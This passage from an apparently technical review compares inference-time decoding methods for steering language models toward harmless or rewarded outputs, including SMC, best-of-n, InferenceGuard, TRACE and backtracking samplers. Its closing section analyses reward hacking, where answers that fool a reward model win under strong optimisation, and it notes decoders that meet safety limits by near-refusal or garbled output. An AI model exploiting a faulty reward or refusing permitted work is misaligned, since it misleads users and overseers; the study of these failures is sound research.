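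Chittepu and colleagues do not report whether the average cost met the limit for the token-level decoders (ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q). They call the penalty a "principled dual-calibrated heuristic" in these cases because the decoders do not sample from the target for which the calculation of λ holds. They add that LARA introduces no approximation beyond the one these methods already make. That is true of the decoding rule, but λ is now meant to keep the average cost within the limit, and the rule may not achieve this.

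The A/B example with a 5% limit shows how the promise can fail. If a violation has cost 1 and a harmless response has cost 0, the average cost is the violation rate, and k ≈ 0.0116 corresponds to a penalty of 4.46 at β = 1. With this penalty, the exact sampler meets the limit, but 8.5% of the late rule's responses are violations. Raising the penalty to 5.03 would bring the late rule down to 5%, though 90% of its responses would still begin with A. An operator can therefore meet the limit despite the token-level error by calibrating on the output of the decoder in use. This takes more computation, because each trial value of λ needs fresh text. Also, the proof that a higher penalty never raises the average cost covers the target but not a token-level decoder. Even for best-of-n, Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates as there were responses per prompt in the calibration,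 because a smaller pool stays closer to the base model than the calibration assumed.

The comparison used 1,024 test prompts. A pair of models scored helpfulness and harm, and GPT-4o-mini served as a second judge. According to the scoring models, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of any decoding-time method. The token-level decoders were more harmless than the base model but less helpful. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under the same kind of cost limit, did better than all the decoding-time methods.

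Best-of-n has advantages here that are unrelated to the step normaliser. It returns unmodified samples from the base model, so steering cannot make them incoherent. Its reward and cost models also score finished responses, the kind they were trained on. CD-Q, which estimates future reward, did best among the token-level decoders, and Chittepu and colleagues attribute the weakness of ARGS and PARGS to how those methods score unfinished text. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about token-level decoding with poor estimates of future value than about token-level decoding with good ones.

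GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-20 responses about the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a larger one. Chittepu and colleagues explain that this judge tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. They recommend relying on the scoring models. But nearly unchanged ratings from an independent judge are also some reason to doubt that the calibrated penalty made the responses much safer.

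### "Almost surely safe" decoding

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for the first requirement, defining a violation as a total cost above a budget. Each token may add to the cost of a response. The decoder tracks the remaining budget, and once it runs out, the response counts as infinitely bad. Their theorem covers a decoding policy that minimises the expected value of this modified objective. If that expected value is finite, the policy exceeds the budget with probability zero, because any over-budget response with positive probability would make the expected value infinite.

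The theorem is about an optimal policy, which InferenceGuard approximates by search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the best quarter, and repeats until the responses are complete. If no continuation looks safe, it samples once more, avoiding the tokens that failed at the same positions. If the second round also fails, it continues with the candidates it has. An optional critic with about 0.7 billion parameters predicts from an unfinished response whether the complete response will stay within budget. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues trained it on five base-model responses for each training prompt.

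The tests used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with a budget of 10. The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. "Penalty" means a score with a fixed λ, and "budget rule" means the infinite-cost rule, implemented as a large finite penalty.

| Decoder | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
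| ARGS | 6.74 | 1.47 | 28.2% | 82 |
| ARGS, penalty | 3.21 | −0.85 | 75.8% | 111 |
| ARGS, cost score only | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
| Best-of-500, penalty (λ = 5) | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Best-of-500, budget rule | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |

With Alpaca, about one response in eleven still broke a constraint that the optimal policy would almost surely meet. Beaver-7B-v3 has had safety training and stays within budget 75.9% of the time by itself. InferenceGuard raised this to 99.7%, and to 100% with the critic. However, zero violations across the 3,400 test prompts would still be compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 0.1%. The same cost model was also used to guide the search, train the critic and score the results, so the 100% excludes any harm that this model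 does not detect. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the reported averages are below zero.

The table also shows the difference between the second requirement and the third. Best-of-500 with the penalty had a much lower average cost than InferenceGuard without the critic (−1.27 against −0.63), but it exceeded the budget four times as often. Under the penalty, making an already safe answer safer still improved its score, which lowers the average cost without preventing any violations.

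Best-of-500 with the budget rule apparently found no safe response for about a third of the prompts. Nearly 30% of Alpaca's responses are within budget, so 500 attempts would almost always include a safe one if every prompt were equally difficult. On the prompts where best-of-500 failed, the base model must write a safe response less than once in a few hundred attempts. InferenceGuard, which selects after every 32 tokens, found safe responses to most of these prompts with far fewer candidates. This is indirect evidence that selecting among unfinished responses matters most where harmless completions are rare.

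Token-by-token steering fared worse. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues added the budget tracker to ARGS and found it ineffective. The tracker has no influence until the budget runs out, and after that the decoder cannot go back, just as a masked decoder cannot leave a dead end. With a penalty, ARGS stayed within budget more often than best-of-500, but it did so by writing very short or garbled answers, which would count as successes if violation rate were the only measure. One reply to a question about a cyberattack was a string of fragments about there being no legal way.

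### Toxicity and the look-ahead

Most experiments on steering models away from harm concern toxicity, and many use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce insults or profanity. Several methods estimate the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic, which is the future value for this constraint.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) makes the estimate computable by replacing the language model and the toxicity classifier with simpler models. The language model's replacement is a hidden Markov model, which moves between 4,096 hidden states and draws each token from a distribution that depends only on the current state. It is fitted to 10 million texts generated by the base model. The classifier's replacement gives every token s a weight w(s) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to get the probability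 that the text is non-toxic.

With these two simplifications the sum over all possible endings becomes manageable. Let H(z, t) be the expected product of the weights still to come when the hidden state is z after t tokens. It is 1 at the end of the text, and before that

H(z, t) = Σ P(z′ | z) · [Σ P(s | z′) · w(s)] · H(z′, t+1)

where the outer sum runs over next states z′ and the inner one over tokens s. One backward pass computes all these values before generation starts. At each step, the decoder then multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the estimated future value and rescales. Generation takes about 1.1 times as long as without steering.

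Weng and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The table includes DExperts, which combines the next-token probabilities of a toxic and a non-toxic model. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a value well above the base model's suggests less fluent writing.

| Base model and method | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 | Prompts with any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
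|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Retrained with DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| TRACE, sharpened | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2B, unsteered | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 |
| Retrained with DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.4 |
| TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 |

TRACE matched retraining on GPT-2 and beat it on Gemma, and it kept the variety of the base model's text, which DPO reduced. Some continuations were still toxic. If 2.6% of prompts have at least one toxic continuation among 25, then at least one continuation in a thousand is toxic. TRACE uses no importance weights and no final check, so errors in its approximations affect the output uncorrected. A better hidden Markov model reduced toxicity. When it was trained on a tenth of the texts, 3% of Gemma's prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 2% when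 it was trained on all of them.

The simplified classifier fits toxicity badly. Its cross-entropy against the Perspective scores, a measure of prediction error, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. Because it only multiplies word weights, it cannot recognise an insult made of ordinary words. TRACE still works well, which suggests that a decoder can prevent much of the toxicity in this test just by avoiding certain words. If so, toxicity is a mild case of the problem, in which harm shows early and safe alternatives are readily available. Perspective API supplied the training scores as well as the test scores, but GPT-4o-mini, as an independent judge, rated TRACE's text slightly less toxic than the DPO model's.

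Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, keep a full neural classifier and approximate its average over future texts. For each likely next token, a smaller model drafts one completion s. The classifier scores it, and its gradient shows how the score would change if the words changed slightly. The estimated future value is

φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s))

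where e(s) is the average word embedding of the draft, that is, its position in the classifier's numerical representation of words, and ē is the expected embedding of similar completions. This is a straight-line approximation around a single draft. It should be good for completions that resemble the draft and may be poor for the others.

Llama 3.2 1B continued 400 prompts ten times each, with at most 25 tokens per continuation. Without steering, 37.25% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Best-of-n reduced this to 2.75% (11 prompts), and the new method reduced it to 0.25% (one prompt). The same classifier steered and scored the text, so these figures measure how well each method satisfied that classifier. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) addresses this by adding Perspective API as a second evaluator. Its method produced less toxic text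 than the baselines on 1,000 prompts, with continuations of 20 tokens.

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, steering towards toxic text, which made the wanted completions rare. On the 200 non-toxic prompts, only 10% led to a toxic continuation without steering. Best-of-n raised this to 37% and the look-ahead method raised it to 88%. Selecting among finished responses worked nearly as well as looking ahead when the target was common, but far worse when it was rare. The same gap would presumably appear when steering towards harmless answers on a prompt where the model seldom writes one.

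### The missing comparison with SMC

None of these experiments compares a token-level rule with SMC, and there appears to be no published experiment that runs both on the same safety target and reports the violation rate of each. Ahmed and colleagues argue against SMC because it can need very many samples, resampling reduces their diversity, and the results depend heavily on a good proposal, but they tested their own method only against best-of-n, beam search and plain sampling.

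The closest evidence comes from other tasks. When Zhao and colleagues sampled rare undesirable outputs, resampling no longer mattered once the proposal included a learned twist. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) directly compared token-level and particle-based decoding on question answering. Its token-level decoder multiplies the next-token probabilities a model gives after several lines of reasoning. Weighting and resampling particles mostly changed the wording of the answers rather than task performance, so the token-level version remained the main method.

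That result may not carry over to harmlessness. When several lines of reasoning by the same model agree on the answer, as they often do, the step normalisers vary little in ways that matter. A safety target can separate continuations much more sharply. The size of the difference for safety is unknown without a direct test.

### What a final exact check adds

If the potential is zero for every violating response, SMC gives those responses a final weight of zero, so it fails to return a compliant response only if every particle violates. If the particles are independent, this quickly becomes very unlikely as their number grows. With ten particles that each violate with probability 0.39, the rate in the leakage example, all ten violate about once in 12,000 runs.

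Particles are not independent after resampling, however, because copies of one prefix share the same opening, and that opening may make a violation likely. Suppose one opening in ten leads to a violation 95% of the time and the others do so 12% of the time. Ten particles with separately drawn openings would all violate in about one run in eight million. If all ten descend from one randomly drawn opening, they would all violate in about 6% of runs. A good twist would lower the chance that the bad opening survives, but a twist that assigns it too high a value would raise that chance.

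Most of this reduction in violations comes from the check itself, which works just as well with a token-level decoder. Restarting that decoder after each violation also gives a violation rate of zero, and the token-level error then determines how many attempts this takes. In the A/B example, choosing the first token by the exact rule and using the base model for the second would cut the chance that ten responses all violate from 14% to about 0.1%.

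As with the faulty check in the A/B example, better sampling cannot remove the harmful responses that a classifier misses, so "no violation ever" means only no violation that the classifier can detect. If 20% of the base model's responses are harmful and the check misses one harmful response in twenty, then about 1.2% of the responses that pass are harmful.

### Falling back to refusal

When every candidate fails the check, the decoder usually returns a fixed refusal. This keeps the violation rate at zero but makes the decoder less helpful. In the A/B example with ten unsteered responses, the user would get a refusal 14% of the time even though safe answers exist. A better estimate of the future value, or better proposals, would then reduce refusals without changing the violation rate.

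*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses a refusal as the fallback when choosing among finished candidates. It scores each candidate's helpfulness and risk relative to the refusal, so the refusal scores zero on both. A small optimisation program then picks a candidate, or a random mixture of several, that keeps the added risk within a cap for that prompt, and returns the refusal if nothing else does. For a question about making a strong chemical reaction at home, the method should choose a suggestion to mix baking soda with vinegar over a refusal or a recipe that produces a toxic gas.

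The cap applies to the mixture as a whole, not to each candidate. In principle, the method could meet a cap of 0.05 by returning an answer with an added risk of 0.1 half the time and refusing otherwise. The guarantee therefore limits the average risk for each prompt, which is stricter than limiting the average over all prompts but still allows some responses to do harm. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Using scores from the same safety classifier, their rule kept 81 more responses that people had judged safe than the best simple cut-off did. How the decoder uses an imperfect score can thus affect helpfulness as much as how it samples.

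Much of the downside of a harmlessness check comes from wrongly rejecting harmless responses. If the check rejects one harmless response in twenty at random, a second attempt usually succeeds. But if it rejects every response that mentions a drug dose, a nurse who asks about a dose will get a refusal every time, because all ten sampled answers will fail and any extra particles will fail for the same reason.

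A model that always refuses would satisfy all the limits in the first table of this section if refusals count as harmless and have a low enough cost. In the tests of Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, ARGS guided by the cost score alone came close to this with Beaver-7B-v3, staying within budget 98.4% of the time while its average reward fell from the base model's 5.83 to 0.01.

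## Limits on what resampling can correct

SMC converges to its target as the number of particles goes to infinity, but a practical decoder runs perhaps ten to a hundred. Whether that is enough depends on how far the proposal is from the target and on how early the weights separate good prefixes from bad ones.

### The exponential sample size

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a decoder weighting only finished responses needs roughly exp(KL(g‖q)) samples, where g is the target and q the proposal. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 responses, and 10 nats about 22,000. Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats per token gives 10 nats in a 500-token response.

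These thresholds are approximate. The theorem is sharp when ln(g(y)/q(y)) stays close to its average for responses from the target. If this log ratio typically varies by s nats, the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about eˢ in either direction. The proof's upper bound is also loose. It guarantees an error of 10% only at 10,000 times the threshold or more.

Below the threshold, a batch can seem adequate while missing most of the target. At 10 nats, a batch of 400 responses has at most a 14% chance of containing any response with ln(g/q) above 8, although ln(g/q) is near 10 for a typical response from the target. The decoder then chooses among responses that the target would rarely produce.

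Measuring a small violation rate is a separate problem, because a proposal that imitates typical responses well may almost never produce the violations that the operator wants to count. Estimating the target's probability of a rare event A with small relative error takes about exp(KL(g_A‖q)) samples from the proposal q, where g_A is the target conditioned on A. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes a gap in this part of the theory with a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

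### Early and late weights

Resampling can avoid the exponential growth if the weights can be computed in small steps during generation. Suppose a response consists of twenty consecutive copies of the A/B problem. Masking has a divergence KL(g‖q) of 0.51 nats on each copy and 10.2 nats in total, so weighting finished responses would take roughly 27,000 of them. But the weight for each copy is known as soon as its second token is sampled. If the decoder resamples at that point, each copy becomes a separate problem that a small set of particles can handle. In the other direction, KL(q‖g), masking alone is 7.4 nats from the target. Resampling with ten particles reduces this to about 0.5 nats, and with a hundred to about 0.005.

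If only the order changes, so that the decoder makes all twenty A/B choices before it writes any of the second tokens, the divergence is still 10.2 nats. But masking's weights now come after the choices are final, and resampling can only copy strings of choices that some particle already has. Under the target, 59% of responses contain at least ten Bs, while masking produces such a string about seven times in a million, so a hundred particles will almost never include one. A twist would solve this version, because the string of As and Bs determines the future value exactly.

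Sometimes no usable twist exists. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) constructs a model that writes D − 1 random bits and then a last bit that makes the total number of 1s odd, except after one secret string, where it makes the total even. The constraint is an even total, so only one response satisfies it. For a program that can only sample from this model, no prefix gives any information about the secret string until the program tries that string itself. The paper proves that every such algorithm, including SMC, needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls to the model, which is about a million for 21 bits.

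The secret string makes this example artificial, though Botta and colleagues think it resembles the unpredictable behaviour of real models on long, unusual text. They also show that the problem can be hard without a secret. If the model generates each bit with a fair coin flip, and the constraint requires the numbers assigned to the 1s to add up to a given total, finding a valid response is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

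A reliable check on prefixes can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed to generate a valid string. Suppose the model flips fair coins and only the string of D zeros is valid. Generating complete strings until one passes takes 2^D · D calls on average, or about 21 million for D = 20. If a check identifies prefixes that can still lead to a valid string, the decoder can redraw each token until it passes, which takes 2D calls on average, or 40. Redrawing tokens gives the same distribution as masking, so in general it has the same bias.

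### How errors in the future value compound

Learned estimates of the future value are never exact, and their errors can accumulate. With an exact twist, every step normaliser after the first equals 1. If the estimate at each prefix differs from the average of the estimates one token later by a factor of up to 1.01, each of these normalisers can lie between 1/1.01 and 1.01. Over 500 steps, their product can range from about 1/145 to 145 (1.01⁵⁰⁰) across responses.

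That is the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. Independent errors of 1% would mostly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.25. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a network that scores a certain style slightly too high will do so at every token.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, where a valid response contains no *c*. The estimate is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a fixed percentage. A 10% error makes the token-level rule choose *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, which raises the expected number of *a*'s in a 500-letter response from 250 to 262. The total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, is then about 0.4. With a 1% error it is about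 0.04. The distance grows with the square root of the response length until it approaches 1.

In the other example, the estimate is right but one token late. The base model generates random bits, and the target favours 1s by a factor of e. The score for a prefix ignores its last bit, so every candidate token gets the same score and the decoder samples from the unsteered base model. The divergence KL(q‖g) is 12 nats for 100 bits. SMC handles this kind of error well because each choice affects the particle's weight one step later, which is soon enough for resampling to correct it.

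Errors do not compound with response length if the estimate is the exact future value for some other potential, because the token-level rule then samples exactly from a slightly wrong target. The ratio a(x)/p(x) between a tuned model and its own base model has this property. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why value estimates taken from language models sometimes guide token choices better than estimates from separately trained networks.

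For estimates without that property, *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* gives bounds in terms of the per-step error ε, which is 0.01 in the 1% example. If a decoder generates a single response of T tokens, its output distribution is within a total variation distance of 2Tε from the target. For 500 tokens and a 1% error, this bound is 10, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The bound is informative at this length only if the error is below 0.1%. The paper also proves that in the worst case every sampler needs computation proportional to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). At 500 tokens, this factor is about 28 for a 1% error and 12 million for a 5% error.

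### Erasing tokens

Resampling replaces a bad prefix with a copy of another particle. Backtracking instead erases the last few tokens and tries again, which works even with a single response. Botta and colleagues tested a method that runs a small classifier after each token. When the classifier detects a mistake, the decoder erases the last B tokens, rewrites them with the model's most likely choices, and continues as before, backtracking at most Q times. Because it rewrites with the most likely tokens, the method searches for a correct answer, and its output does not follow the constrained target.

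Backtracking was tested on a small transformer trained to write balanced brackets, using prompts the model had previously failed. Ordinary sampling completed 33% of these correctly, and allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised this to 92%. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, four backtracks of four tokens each cut errors from 240 to 179.

In a more realistic test, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model wrote test cases for a short Python function. The table gives the number of distinct correct test cases as a share of the 800 requested.

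| Method | Distinct and correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, best settings | 66.0% | 4.2 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% | 3.8 |
| Backtracking, random classifier | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Backtracking, trained classifier | 71.4% | 1.1 |
| Backtracking, perfect check | 71.9% | 2.2 |

The gain over ordinary sampling is only a little larger than its uncertainty. The trained classifier did almost as well as a perfect check, so the language model probably limited the result. Allowing ten backtracks instead of four lowered the score to 69.2%.

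Rohatgi and colleagues developed a backtracking method, VGB, that does sample from the target. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. At a prefix x, the decoder stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it adds a token s or deletes the last token, with probabilities proportional to

- p(s | x) · V̂(xs) for adding s
- V̂(x) for deleting the last token of x

where V̂ is the estimated future value. These weights make the walk reversible. In the long run, it crosses from any prefix to a longer one as often as it crosses back, at a rate proportional to p(xs) · V̂(xs). A complete response y has only one neighbour, the prefix it came from, so the walk visits y in proportion to p(y) · φ(y), which is the target. The estimates for unfinished text cancel out of this result and affect only how long the walk takes.

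The main theorem assumes that the decoder knows the exact potential of a finished response and that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true future value. Under these assumptions, a run of roughly H² · (1 + ε)⁴ moves brings the distribution of complete responses as close to the target as desired, where H is the length of a response. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of two therefore multiply the time by up to 16 but do not bias the result. If a run ends on an unfinished response, the program must start again, up to about H times.

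The guarantee is much weaker if the estimates are good only on average over responses from the target. The number of moves grows with H⁵, and the output is no longer guaranteed to be close to the target. The theorem guarantees only a minimum probability for typical target responses, which for 500 tokens and a 10% failure rate is about 1/240,000 of their target probability. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that several more familiar conditions, including a small mean squared error in the estimated soft value, are not enough for any efficient algorithm, so a value network with a low test loss may still be useless for guiding decoding.

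On the three-letter problem with a trained value network, VGB came closer to the target than the token-level rule did, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than the token-level rule, with an error of 70 compared with 92 and standard errors of 7 to 8, but showed no clear advantage in the types of objects tested or the number of distinct tests. When the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking. Instead of a trained network, that test used a score that assumed a fixed chance of error for each remaining token. The practical version of VGB stops at the first complete response it reaches, which saves time but can bias the distribution.

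### Guarantees for a finite number of particles

In 2026, two papers proved how many particles are enough for SMC with language models. Golowich and colleagues show that when the base model is the proposal, the total variation distance from the target is at most

√( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

for N particles. Here C is the largest ratio between the exact rule's probability for a token and the base model's, and D limits how much the twist's intermediate targets differ from the true ones, measured by the χ² divergence. A response that is a thousand times too rare under the twist affects this divergence far more than it affects the KL divergence. In the A/B example C is 10, because the exact rule always chooses a safe token after A and the base model does so a tenth of the time.

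The table shows what the theorems require for a 500-token response and a total variation distance of 0.1.

| Method and assumptions | Particles that are enough |
|---|---|
| Base model as proposal, perfect twist, C = 2 | 50 million |
| Base model as proposal, 0.1% error per step, scores that change by at most a factor of 2 per token | 3 million |
| SMC with rejection, χ² divergence of at most 1/500² at each step | 100 |
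| SMC with rejection, perfect twist | 1 |

The second row uses the bound in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. This bound requires scores that never drop to zero, so it does not cover hard constraints. The last two rows are for a variant by Golowich and colleagues that uses the twist to accept or reject each new token, instead of drawing the token first and weighting the particle afterwards. This improves the proposal without scoring the entire vocabulary.

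No one runs millions of particles, so the first two rows guarantee nothing about practical decoders. They also don't show that such decoders fail, since the bounds may be very loose. For the perfect twist in the first row, Golowich and colleagues prove only that the number of particles needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the length. For 500 tokens, that square root is about 22.

They also prove that some growth with length is unavoidable for any method that chooses its particles without using scores from later steps, even if the estimates are always within a constant factor of the true values. The lower bound for a sequence of H tokens is log H / (4 log log H), which is below 2 even for a million tokens, so it is too small to matter in practice. The result suggests that methods that look ahead might do better.

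The experiments support the role of C more directly. Qwen3-0.6B served as the base model with one prompt and as the target with another, and the twist was the exact future value. With 32 particles and 32 tokens, the sampling error rose with the divergence between the base and target distributions.

### Particle collapse and premature pruning

Each round of resampling removes some openings. Drawing 32 particles with replacement from 32 of equal weight drops a little over a third of them by chance. After enough rounds, all the survivors descend from a single particle, on average about 62 rounds earlier. Unequal weights make this happen sooner. Power-SMC's 64 particles with only six distinct prefixes were an example of this particle collapse. Resampling only when the effective sample size is low slows the loss but cannot recover lost openings.

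Pruning does the most harm when the twist scores a good prefix too low. In the long-essay version of the A/B example, suppose one particle in ten has chosen B, and the twist scores A correctly at 0.1 but gives B 0.01 instead of 0.9. Resampling then eliminates B in about 90% of runs. In the rest, later weights correct the mistake and the decoder nearly always returns B. Overall, the decoder returns B about 10% of the time, compared with 50% without resampling. The estimate of Z is still unbiased, but only because a few runs with very large weights make up for the many that lost B.

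*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) measures resampling on mathematical reasoning. After each reasoning step, it weights and resamples particles using a process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with a budget of 64 responses. Tree search here keeps the highest-scoring steps in several independent branches.

| Model | Single response | Best-of-n | Tree search | Particles |
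|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The particle method reached the same accuracy as tree search with a quarter to a sixteenth of the budget. Puri and colleagues argue that random resampling tolerates errors in the reward model because it gives lower-scoring solutions some chance to continue, unlike a search that always keeps the top scores. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the particle method beat tree search by at most 3.4 percentage points (one problem) for the two Llama models and 6.7 points (two problems) for the smaller Qwen model.

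The particles may have lacked variety despite the gains. Puri and colleagues also split the budget into independent groups of 16 particles, each resampled separately, and on a 100-problem subset this gave better results overall than one large set. With separate groups, a solution with a mistakenly high score can displace only the others in its own group. Repeating the run while preserving one solution from the previous run made no marked difference.

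Their target multiplies the base model's probability by the reward for every step, whereas in twisted SMC each new score replaces the old one. This matters for pruning when a solution that turns out to be right gets an early score of 0.2. In twisted SMC, that score stops counting against the solution once it is replaced. In a product of step rewards it remains, and no number of particles would remove the penalty.

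Early pruning is worse when the reward model is overconfident. On MATH500, both process reward models examined in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* give scores that are too extreme for how often the solutions are right, and the weaker model's scores are further off. When the weaker model guided Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME problems, the paper's modified resampling consistently beat the standard scheme at particle counts from 2 to 32.

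Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-32 on each MATH500 problem separately, running each method 100 times. SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, so its better average did not come from large gains on a few. But they used the reward model to choose the best final particle, and the task needs only one correct answer, so a set of particles that no longer covers half of the target distribution can still score well.

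### Model calls, memory and delay

The table compares the generation work for a 500-token response, excluding reward-model calls. The figures for VGB assume perfect estimates of future value. The estimates for adding and deleting a token are then equal, so half of all moves delete a token, and the walk takes about 500² moves to reach full length.

| Method | Tokens generated | Steps in sequence | When the user can see text |
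|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level rule | 500 | 500 | Immediately |
| Weighting 32 finished responses | 16,000 | 500 | At the end |
| SMC, 32 particles | 16,000 | 500 | Once all particles share an opening |
| VGB | About 125,000 | About 250,000 | At the end |

A graphics card can extend all the particles at once, so SMC's delay grows more slowly than its computation, but VGB has to make its moves one after another. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the added computation and say the quadratic growth may be a basic limit for algorithms of this kind. The bracket and letter-avoidance tests used sequences of only 32 tokens, where the problem is much milder.

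Scoring often takes longer than generation. Puri and colleagues note that hosting and running a reward model can add considerable delay. In their tests, the reward model had 7 billion parameters, while some of the models it guided had 1 or 1.5 billion. Scoring once per reasoning step instead of once per token reduces the number of calls but lets a bad particle continue longer before resampling can remove it.

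Each particle also takes up memory, because a language model stores intermediate results for every token in the prefix to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, these results take about 131 kilobytes per token, or roughly 2 gigabytes for 32 particles of 500 tokens with no text in common, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. Particles copied from the same prefix can share its stored results, so collapsed particles need less memory than diverse ones. Puri and colleagues say that, with such sharing, generating all the particles takes no more work in total than writing N complete answers.

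Streaming, which chat services use to show an answer while the model is still writing it, is harder to combine with resampling. Until SMC has chosen a particle, it can safely show only the opening that all current particles share, because later resampling cannot change that part. If 32 equally weighted particles resample every 20 tokens, their common ancestor is on average about 1,240 tokens back, which is longer than many complete answers. Text appears sooner if the particles collapse, but the decoder has then lost the variety that was meant to correct its errors.

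A decoder could instead choose one particle after each block of text, show that block, and start the next block with fresh particles. This limits the delay to one block, but each choice becomes final before the rest of the response is generated, so the result again depends on the estimated future value. Streaming also weakens a final safety check, because if harm is detectable only in the finished response, the user has already read it by the time the check finds it. An operator who wants to prevent every detectable violation therefore has to hold the text back until the check is complete, whichever sampler is used.

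## Whether a closer match to the target gives better responses

A closer match to the target may not give better responses. The argument for correcting token-level rules is that they sample from a different distribution than the target, which expresses what people want from a response. The claim about the different distribution is secure. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves that a decoder that generates one response without correction cannot come arbitrarily close to the target unless its reward model is perfect, and Kempton and Burrell's measurements show that the gap can be large. But a target can misrepresent what people want, and even when the target is good, a sampler can move much closer to it without changing anything a reader cares about.

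### What a correction can change

Let h(y) be the quality of a response, for instance 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let W(y) be the product of the step normalisers along y. By the weight identity, the target's probability for y is W(y)/Z times the rule's, and the average of W over the rule's responses is Z. Replacing the rule with an exact sampler therefore changes the average quality by

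E_g[h] − E_q[h] = Cov_q(h, W) / Z

where the covariance is over the rule's own responses. In the A/B example with masking, set h to 1 for responses that begin with B. The covariance is 0.072, and dividing by 0.18 gives 0.4, which is the difference between the target's 50% and masking's 10%.

The correction improves quality only if the responses with large W, which the rule produces too rarely, tend to be better. The KL divergence depends on how much W varies, but it doesn't show whether that variation is related to quality.

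### Exact sampling from a faulty reward

With a faulty reward, an exact sampler can give worse responses than a token-level rule. Suppose a base model writes a good answer 50% of the time, a poor one 49% of the time, and an equally poor one that fools the reward model 1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 1, 0 and 2, respectively. The table gives the share of good answers under the exact target and under a rule that applies the reward only at the last token. The result for that rule depends on which answers begin with the same token.

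| β | Exact target | Late rule, misleading answers have their own first token | Late rule, good answers have their own first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 97% | 50% |

A token-level error can protect users from a bad reward, but only by chance. At β = 0.25, more than half of the exact sampler's answers are misleading. If the misleading answers have their own first token, the late rule does far better, because it samples that token only 1% of the time whatever the reward. If the good answers have their own first token instead, the late rule can't sample it more often, and half of its answers are poor or misleading at every strength.

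The rise and fall in the exact column is typical of reward hacking. As 1/β grows, the average true reward under the target changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the reward model's score under that target. The average starts to fall when this covariance becomes negative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses conditions of this kind to find the best setting for several samplers. The method needs a sample of true rewards, which could come from a stronger judge that would take too much computation to run on every response.

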